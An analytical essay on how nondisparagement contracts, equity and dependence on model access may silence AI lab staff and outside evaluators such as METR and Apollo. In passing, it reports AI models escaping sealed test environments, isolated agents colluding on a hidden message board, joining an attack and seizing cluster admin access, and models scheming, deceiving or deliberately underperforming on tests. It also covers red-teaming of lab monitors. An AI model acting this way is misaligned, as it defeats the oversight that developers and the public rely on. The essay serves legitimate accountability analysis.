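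A nondisparagement agreement forbids criticism but normally doesn't require praise. A signer who volunteers that her old lab takes safety seriously may well mean it, and the contract alone is a poor reason to disbelieve her. But many such comments together can give a false impression even if each is honest, because the agreements keep critics quiet. Suppose 100 people leave a lab, of whom 40 think well of it and 60 think badly of it, and half of each group would like to say so. If all of them are free to speak, the public hears 20 favourable opinions and 30 unfavourable ones. If all of them have signed and keep their word, the public hears only the 20 favourable ones.

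### Saying that one is free to speak

Silence is easiest to interpret when people say what they have signed. Irving's statement in the LessWrong discussion is a good model. He wrote that he wasn't under any nondisparagement agreement and never had been, and that he had left OpenAI before his vesting cliff and had never held vested equity in it. He also disclosed a more ordinary, time-limited promise to Alphabet, Google's parent company, not to recruit its staff, so readers could see which restrictions still applied to him. Another person wrote that they had never "to my knowledge" been under a nondisparagement agreement with OpenAI. That is honest but less reassuring, since many people at Google DeepMind didn't know about their own clause until 2026.

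Before Irving made that statement, Nanda had pointed out that Irving had publicly attacked Altman in November 2023 and so clearly felt able to criticise OpenAI. Someone replied that Irving might have been going as far as he thought a contract allowed. Nanda turned out to be right, but the reply was fair, because a person who feels able to make one harsh criticism may still be holding back a worse one.

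Someone who says she is free to speak may also be mistaken. Korbak wrote in September 2026 that he was happy to be allowed to criticise OpenAI, weeks before it fired him. A former employee can be more certain because she has no job to lose, but she is usually still under a confidentiality agreement, so by "free to speak" she probably means free to give opinions.

A former employee who has a criticism but doesn't want a fight may prefer to leave people unsure whether she has signed anything that limits what she can say. Once she says she is free to speak, observers can treat her silence as a choice, and journalists will ask what she really thinks.

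Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has suggested a way to make current employees' silence informative. A lab would mark certain public statements as especially important, and employees could anonymously add corrections that would appear beside those statements. Barnes thought this would suit a promise to pause development at a given level of capability until certain protections were in place. If hundreds of employees could safely contradict such a promise and none did, readers would have a good reason to believe it. If employees didn't trust that they were really anonymous, their silence would reveal little.

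### Questions to ask about a silence

1. What statement is missing? Someone who hasn't criticised a lab may have spoken openly about AI risk in general, and the reverse is just as possible.
2. Would she know? A recruiter who left in 2021 can't have seen test results for a 2026 model, so it means nothing that she hasn't mentioned them.
3. What has she signed? She may be free of one agreement and still be bound by another.
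4. Why did the lab ask her to sign? If everyone had to, her signature reveals very little. If the lab asked only people it had fallen out with, that is a better clue than her silence.
5. How often do similar people speak when they are certainly free? If one in 50 does, her silence is hardly worth noticing.
6. Does she criticise anyone in public? Some people dislike doing it and would be just as quiet about a university or a charity.
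7. Has anyone asked her? A journalist can first ask whether anything limits her answer, and then ask for her opinion. If she answers the first question and declines the second, the journalist at least knows whether a contract is the reason.

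## Evaluators who depend on labs for model access

A lab's main leverage over third-party evaluators is their access to its models. They don't work for the lab, so it can't fire them or cancel their shares. This leverage matters because evaluators are often the only outsiders who have seen an unreleased model.

### What evaluators need

An evaluator needs the model early enough to finish testing before release, ideally in a version with its safeguards switched off. It also needs the model's chain of thought, because a model might fail a test of dangerous abilities on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately. Only the lab's staff can answer some questions, so METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to check whether anything about the model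 could make the results misleading.

Investigating an accident requires more access. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

A lab can refuse access, or agree to it and then deliver the model late, withhold the reasoning records, set a narrow question or insist on reviewing the draft. Any of these may have an innocent explanation. In summer 2026, Anthropic's models got out of sealed test environments and into the systems of real organisations. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that the company then stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and later resumed them with new requirements for evaluators. The pause was probably sensible, but evaluators had no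 say in when their access ended.

### Access, money, approval and staff

An evaluator may depend on a lab for more than access. The lab might pay its fees, give it free computing or offer to buy it. An evaluator also needs the lab's consent to publish confidential material, and the lab could use that power to remove something embarrassing. Evaluators and labs hire from each other, so the author of a report may be judging former colleagues or a future employer.

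Staff have moved between labs and evaluators in both directions. Balesni was at Apollo and Korbak was at the UK AI Security Institute when they worked on the 2025 paper about monitorability, and both later joined OpenAI. Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI in 2025, now works at METR. Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and then founded METR, said in TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside. These few cases don't suggest that moving between employers makes people timid, but the people involved are among the most outspoken in the field.

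METR's *Careers* page lists base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". That makes it easier for researchers to turn down a lab job, although METR is a nonprofit and can't offer shares.

### METR's terms

METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its assessments, or donations from employees of frontier labs. It lists foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute among its funders, and earns a little from advising the European AI Office. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. METR's restrictions don't exclude money from investors in labs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, gets much of its money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

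METR does accept free access and large amounts of free tokens, the units in which labs meter use of their models. It used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation. That is just over 0.5 percent of the $71 million, so METR could probably afford to pay for its tokens. But it can't buy access to a model that the lab doesn't sell, so needing the lab's permission puts much more pressure on METR than the free tokens do.

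METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Its confidentiality policy restricts what staff say. METR sorts information into six levels of sensitivity and uses animal codenames for unreleased models, even when everyone in the conversation knows which model is meant. Staff may comment on labs only on the basis of public information. They may say that a lab's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Outside official statements, they should avoid sweeping claims, such as saying that no lab has a model close to being able to do a certain task.

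That last example is a reassuring claim, so the policy restricts reassurance as well as warnings. But it also prevents METR's staff from informally warning people about something they saw in a confidential test. They have to put the warning in an official report, and the lab may have a say over the evidence in it.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. METR can also test American models independently once they are on sale, but by then it can't influence the release.

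### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, about the risk that AI agents inside a company will deliberately cause harm. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, but had no editorial control over the rest.

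This arrangement protects METR's freedom to publish conclusions more than its freedom to publish the evidence for them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the systems monitoring them. To check this, a reader would need to know how the monitors work and where they fail. Companies have good reason to keep those details secret, because someone could use them to get past the monitors. METR could also publish an alarming conclusion without the evidence, but the company could then call it unsupported, and METR couldn't fully answer.

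Working with four companies at once gives METR some protection, because if one withdrew after seeing a harsh private report while the others stayed, people would ask why. This fails if all four object to the same finding, and it doesn't help with a company that isn't among the four, such as xAI.

### Apollo, the UK institute and Epoch AI

Apollo has also given labs unwelcome results. In 2025 it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic published the advice in its safety report on the model. Apollo's advice is good evidence that an evaluator can be blunt with a lab it depends on. But Anthropic risked fairly little by publishing it, because the company had since changed the model and could say that the final version behaved better.

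Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so no lab can threaten its budget. But OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the institute and its American counterpart as voluntary. A government can threaten to legislate if a lab stops cooperating, but it also has reasons besides model access to stay on good terms with labs. Britain's 2025 partnership with OpenAI, for example, covered possible investment in the country as well as the sharing of safety information.

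Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, is a clearer example of a problem with money. In November 2024 it launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best models could solve less than 2 percent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25 percent. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which its contract had prevented it from saying earlier. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. Epoch was holding back a set that OpenAI couldn't access.

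Epoch admitted that it should have pushed harder for the right to disclose OpenAI's funding. It did publish an unflattering result about its funder in April 2025, when it tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10 percent. That score doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated, since the public model was different, OpenAI had used more computing power in its own test, and Epoch had updated the problems. The larger failure was that for six weeks nobody outside could take the funding into account when judging the benchmark.

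Technology that hides test questions from labs could solve part of the FrontierMath problem. Researchers at Google DeepMind have described a way to run a test in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This would keep a lab from training on the questions, but the lab could still decide which model to submit.

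### How access grew

In early 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements that gave it no right to share its findings outside the labs. It couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular task) and never saw the version OpenAI released. METR later asked people not to say it had audited either model.

In 2024 critics complained that the labs barely used outside evaluators. METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023, although many people in the field assumed that it routinely tested models before release. The only recent example the critics could find was limited access that Google DeepMind had given the UK institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Someone who had worked on METR's access said that Anthropic was rebuilding its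 systems at the time and that both organisations kept changing their points of contact. An evaluator can therefore lose access for practical reasons, without having displeased the lab.

METR began publishing reports on OpenAI models in August 2024, and by 2025 it was explaining the limits of its work in some detail. It warned that it had tested o3 for a relatively short time and with simple tools. For GPT-5, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its report. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had redacted: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report it had sent OpenAI six days before the release. He said the redactions had not affected the conclusions.

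In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR said it had never had so much access. Its questions helped Anthropic discover internal miscommunications about how the company's training methods might make models' reasoning harder to monitor. But METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and said its methods wouldn't work against a developer trying to game the review.

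By 2026 evaluators were testing the labs' defences. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and in October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses.

### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same.

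The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having lab staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at another lab at the same time. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

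On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may ask for redactions only in narrow categories such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they are justified. Anthropic compared this to regulators stationing examiners in large banks. Unlike those examiners, whom a bank can't remove, METR has access because Anthropic chose to grant it.

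METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while the two sides get to know each other. New evaluators therefore have a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic when they have no reputation to protect them.

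Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was supposed to be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Faculty may still do honest work, but Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation contract if it falls out with Anthropic.

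OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than METR had proposed |
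| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs and the inner workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz points out that the evaluators have no access to OpenAI's Slack and that nobody is checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which at least suggests Goodfire isn't hoping to be bought.

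Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee says that a monitor was off for a month, for example, Apollo needs logs that prove it or OpenAI's confirmation before publishing the claim. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. These terms protect OpenAI from rumours and still let Apollo warn readers. But employees may not volunteer much, since OpenAI had recently fired Korbak, its contact for METR's investigation.

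### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan changed this system and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

The researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new auditing system for two years. In this system, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, without warning the auditor. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

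Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories were over the legal limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements put the figure at 59 percent. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people. The factories also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

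The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one achieved. Some would also be easier to copy than others:

- A central pool would transfer well. Labs could pay into a fund that someone else distributes, which would help with the question that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, raised in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026): who pays evaluators for their work? It would do little for METR, which already takes no fees.
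- Random assignment would be harder, because only a handful of evaluators can do this work and they have different skills. A regulator could instead choose among the qualified ones, or rotate them.
- Repeat checks might work even better than in Gujarat. A factory's smoke changes from day to day, but a lab can keep an exact copy of a model for a second evaluator to test.
- Bonuses for accuracy would be hard to design, because nobody knows the right answer. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the settings tested.

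The law also required the Gujarat factories to let auditors in, so the researchers could change who chose the auditor. An AI lab could generally keep out an evaluator it disliked, even one picked by a regulator. Changing how evaluators are paid without also guaranteeing them access would therefore leave labs with most of their power.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In August 2026, METR and Redwood reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motive. If dependence silences evaluators, it should have done so in this case, because the incident was deeply embarrassing to OpenAI and OpenAI held nearly all the evidence.

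According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 word-for-word extracts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. METR stated at the top of the public version that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

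OpenAI also became more open after the investigators raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. It had planned to have them on site for two days, but invited them back twice, for six days in total. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so a less persistent team would have published a worse report, possibly without knowing it.

In an unusually frank footnote, METR explained that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and that its investigators had been "consciously aware" that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. These considerations affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but stood by their claims and conclusions.

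This is rare direct evidence that dependence on a lab can affect what evaluators publish, but it doesn't show how much. The investigators might have only softened a few adjectives, or they might have left out a damaging inference that they thought was probably right but couldn't prove. Their motive wasn't simply selfish, since the public also loses if labs stop inviting investigators in. But whatever the motive, readers who want to know how bad the incident was get a milder report.

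The scope of the investigation probably mattered more than the tone of the report. OpenAI asked the investigators to look at events from 26 June to 13 July. Platformer reports that, by OpenAI's own account, agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July, so the period under investigation ended just as the more worrying breach began. There were practical reasons for a narrow scope, since OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way and the investigators already had so much to read that they had to hand much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. But the investigators couldn't have reported on the later breach, however willing they were to criticise OpenAI, because they weren't allowed to investigate it.

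### Other criticism from METR

In May 2026 METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) replied that the evidence didn't adequately support this conclusion. It found that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone.

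METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It gave reasons that outsiders could check, including its own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field. Readers who suspect that METR criticized the argument but accepted the conclusion as a diplomatic compromise can examine those reasons themselves.

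Five months later Anthropic gave METR the broadest access any evaluator had received from it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that labs routinely punish critical evaluators. But after the summer's incidents, Anthropic needed an evaluator that people would believe, and METR's willingness to criticise was part of what made it useful. A less famous evaluator couldn't count on the same treatment. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in exchange for their privileged access.

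### Why criticism can't show what is missing

Published criticism can show that an evaluator is willing to embarrass a lab, but not how much more the evaluator would have published if it hadn't needed the lab. If one evaluator publishes all five serious flaws it finds in a model, and another publishes only five of the nine it finds in a similar model to stay on good terms with the lab, their reports will look equally independent.

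Disclosure helps with some omissions. Evaluators can state which questions they didn't investigate and note that the lab removed something. Omissions that evaluators make on their own are harder to disclose because they would have to notice them first, and the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment had little idea how much their role had biased them. Evaluators also can't disclose evidence that the lab never mentioned to them.

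Comparing versions of a report would reveal more. METR published both its original review of Anthropic's February report and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It listed the differences and recommended the original. OpenAI could do something similar for the Hugging Face investigation by letting a government body read the private report and say whether the public one gives a fair picture, without publishing any secrets.

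Researchers could also compare what evaluators write about a model before release, when they need the lab's permission to test it, with what other people find once anyone can buy access. If the early reports were regularly milder, and the later testers hadn't had more time or better methods, that would suggest dependence on the lab was softening the early reports. The comparison wouldn't work for models that a lab uses only internally, because nobody can test those without its permission.

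## What current and former lab staff have said in public

In 2026, many people warned about AI while they still had a lot to lose, which counts against the argument that jobs and shares keep researchers quiet. How much it counts depends on what each of them stood to lose and what kind of risk statement they made. For those who resigned, it also depends on whether they had said the same thing while still employed.

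| Speaker | Position | Stake at the time | Kind of statement | Said publicly while employed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team | Holding not public | Criticism of OpenAI | General risk yes, criticism no |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Led safeguards research at Anthropic | Holding not public | General alarm, vague criticism | No known case |
| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | Researcher at OpenAI | Holding not public | Criticism of OpenAI | No known case |
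| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Trained models at Anthropic, earlier at OpenAI | No Anthropic shares, some OpenAI equity | General alarm, criticism of both labs | No known case |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | His job and any equity | General estimate, remarks on Anthropic's plans | Yes, still employed |
| Samuel Marks, September 2026 | Leads a research team at Anthropic | His job and any equity | General alarm | Yes, still employed |

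### Four resignations

In 2023, while he worked at OpenAI, Leike publicly put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 10 and 90 percent. But he didn't tell the public that he disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, or that the team he led sometimes struggled to get computing power. He revealed both within days of resigning, and wrote that the disagreement had gone on for quite some time. OpenAI had announced in 2023 that his team would get a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, so for a while the public could have believed the team was better supplied than Leike thought it was.

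He may have kept quiet because he still hoped to win the argument inside the company, which is Nanda's reason for caution and has little to do with money. Whatever his reason, he didn't share his view of OpenAI with the public until after he left, though he had shared his view of AI while he worked there.

Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in a New York Times essay because the company had started putting advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued that people tell chatbots about their illnesses and relationships, and that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, she wrote that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. Her criticism was specific, but it was about a commercial product rather than catastrophe, and OpenAI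 had already made the advertising public, so she could explain her main objection without revealing a secret.

Sharma left Anthropic in the same week with a letter that was much harder to interpret. He wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported him as saying that the safety team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". The longer passage that The Decoder quotes is less pointed, because Sharma wrote that he had seen this "within myself, within the organization" and throughout society.

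He gave no example, so a reader can't tell whether he had watched managers overrule a safety finding or was reflecting on how hard it is to live by one's values. He may have been vague because of a confidentiality agreement, or because he wanted to stay on good terms with a company whose shares he may have wanted to sell. But this may also just be how he writes, since he said he was leaving to write and perhaps take a degree in poetry.

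Coxon was far blunter, and the labs had less hold over him than over almost anyone else in the industry. As Mills reported, he left Anthropic after only four months, before its vesting cliff. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon was leaving the industry, so he wasn't protecting a future job at a lab either. He kept his OpenAI equity but criticised OpenAI anyway. His case adds little evidence, because nobody doubted that a person with little to lose will speak.

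He also claimed less than the headlines suggested. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners under pressure. He thought the labs' safety work wasn't enough given how fast the companies were racing but, as Stanciuc points out, he didn't call it fake. His conclusion that neither company was acting responsibly was therefore about the race, and he cited no previously undisclosed incident to support it.

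In the thread, which TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes at length, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He named nobody, and outsiders can't check what he heard. His account of the campaign has also come into question. He told Fox News that he hadn't worked with third parties, but Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm tried to book an interview for him on 9 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*.

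Sources give different dates for Coxon's post. Nolan gives Monday, most others give Tuesday 8 September, and L'ADN's *Le tweet de Jacob Coxon, une vaste opération de manipulation ?* gives the 9th. The ID number of a post on X encodes the time it was posted, which for Coxon's was 00:04 UTC on 9 September. It was still Tuesday afternoon in California, so only Nolan's date is wrong.

### Hubinger and Marks

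Hubinger replied about 83 minutes after Coxon posted, calculated by the same method. Stanciuc describes Hubinger's reply as "unprompted", which is hard to accept because Hubinger opened by saying that Coxon was correct. But Hubinger had far more to lose than Coxon, since he was still running a team at Anthropic and the company was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

His estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade drew most of the attention. In the same exchange, according to TheWrap, he wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence emerging once AI systems start improving themselves. He may well believe this, and METR's reviewers also thought the current risk was low. But because he was reassuring about the models his employer sells, his posts don't show whether a current employee could safely call one of those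 models dangerous.

He came closest to criticising Anthropic when he wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he added that he believed the company was trying its best.

Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If he is right, this is evidence against the idea that equity makes people think the risks are lower. Senior staff have often been at a company longer, and early staff hold far more equity, so if equity had that effect, we would expect the most senior people to be the least worried.

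The same pattern could have other explanations. Anthropic's earliest employees joined a small company founded by people who feared AI, while someone who joined in 2026 may have just wanted a good job. The difference would then come from who chose to join, and equity might still have made the early staff less worried than they would otherwise have been. Senior people may also know more about what the next models can do, or feel safer admitting their fears to Marks. He gave no figures, and he knows Anthropic much better than the other labs.

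Marks and Coxon could both be right. The most senior people may be the most frightened, and may also choose their public words most carefully because reporters and investors read more into them. In that case, a journalist who wants to know what a lab's staff believe would learn more from a candid conversation with a team leader than from an interview with the chief executive.

### "Jacob took the group chat public"

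Several other current employees spoke publicly in the same week. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Kirsch, who was still at Google DeepMind, wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Balesni and Korbak posted while working at OpenAI, three weeks before their dismissal was reported.

The best evidence that staff had been withholding their views comes from a New York Times report in The Irish Times. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues about Coxon's thread. "It's just public-facing now." Another wrote approvingly that Coxon had taken the group chat public. Both were writing privately within the company, which makes their messages more convincing than a former employee's recollection.

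They don't show why the staff had kept these views to themselves. Connor Leahy, who directs the American branch of ControlAI, told the newspaper that people had been "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist". ControlAI is a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, but Leahy's explanation resembles what Buteau's friend and others in the field have said about losing face. Neither Leahy nor the employees in the chat mentioned shares.

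More than a thousand lab employees had publicly called for ways to slow AI down six weeks before Coxon's statement, so staff had withheld less than it might seem. Coxon added the vivid claim that people inside the labs expect they might die.

### The letters of 2024 and 2026

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI began releasing former staff from their nondisparagement terms, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the labs had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

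1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about a risk after other channels have failed.

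Seven of the 13 signatories gave their names, including Hilton and Kokotajlo, and six of those seven had already left the lab they were writing about. Of the five signatories who still worked at a lab, only Nanda, at Google DeepMind, signed by name. The other four, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous.

"Pacing the Frontier", the letter of 28 July 2026, had 1,134 signatures by the end of its first day, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that evening (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Willison found 1,324 a few days later, and the total eventually reached 1,386. On the first day, 267 signatories (24 percent) were anonymous, compared with four of the five serving employees who signed in 2024.

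Some of that change probably reflects less fear, but the requests also differed. In 2024 the signatories asked their employers to give up power over them. The 2026 signatories criticised no company and did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request, and Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories, so employees of either company who signed were agreeing with their bosses.

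The letter she signed may also have been milder than her own views. In a commentary in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Soares complained that the letter was "softpedaling". The letter opens by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares found this a strange way to describe a technology that some experts think has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation and others a 90 percent chance. He also thought the phrase "emerging risks" let the public think of hacking while the signatories thought of extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but thought this was deliberate and wise because a harsher letter would have had fewer signatures.

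Mowshowitz is probably right about that, but it makes the letter a poor measure of what its signatories believe. Suppose a thousand people sign a statement that the risk is at least 1 percent. Some may privately believe 2 percent and others 50, and the wording hides the difference. The letter softens many people's views at once, but to build a coalition rather than to protect anyone's shares. Some signatories said more in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the situation "a deadly race", and his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development. But only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left a comment.

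The signature rates differ between companies. Andrew Trask counted the names on the evening of the launch and compared them with employee numbers from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his results:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff were about to become very rich, and they signed the statement at three times the rate of OpenAI's staff. If large equity holdings reliably discouraged people from expressing general alarm, we would expect Anthropic's rate to be lower than OpenAI's. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of equity, because Anthropic also attracts more people who worry about AI and its chief executive signed. But it is hard to argue from these rates that equity much affects whether staff sign this kind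 of statement.

The 90 percent at Anthropic who didn't sign include salespeople, recruiters and people who never saw the letter, as well as people who disagreed with it, so their silence reveals very little.

### Did staff wait for their leaders?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as TIME reported. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised it, explained in *Statement on AI Risk* that experts could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make this easier. Most of Anthropic's current employees joined after their chief executive had said publicly that AI might wipe out humanity, so saying the same took them much less courage than it would have at a company that denied it.

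Lab leaders and staff spoke publicly about slowing AI down at about the same time. In the days around the July letter, Altman told a podcast that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Hubinger and Marks posted on a Tuesday evening, and Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace the following Saturday. Altman agreed shortly afterwards. Current employees had therefore spoken bluntly before Amodei's essay appeared, although he had signed the July letter and they knew roughly where he stood.

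They did wait for Coxon. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how this can happen. Suppose a lab has 100 equally worried researchers. If the first will speak out alone, the second once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, all 100 will soon have spoken. But if the second researcher also needs two colleagues to go first, the first will speak and nobody will join in. An outsider would think the first lab's staff were terrified and the second lab had a lone eccentric, although the only difference is how many colleagues one researcher needs to hear from before speaking.

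If researchers behave like this, a long public silence can end within days without anyone changing their mind or any company changing its rules. A chief executive's statement could also end the silence by reassuring many people at once. The earlier silence would then be weak evidence of how worried people were or how harshly the lab would have treated them for speaking out.

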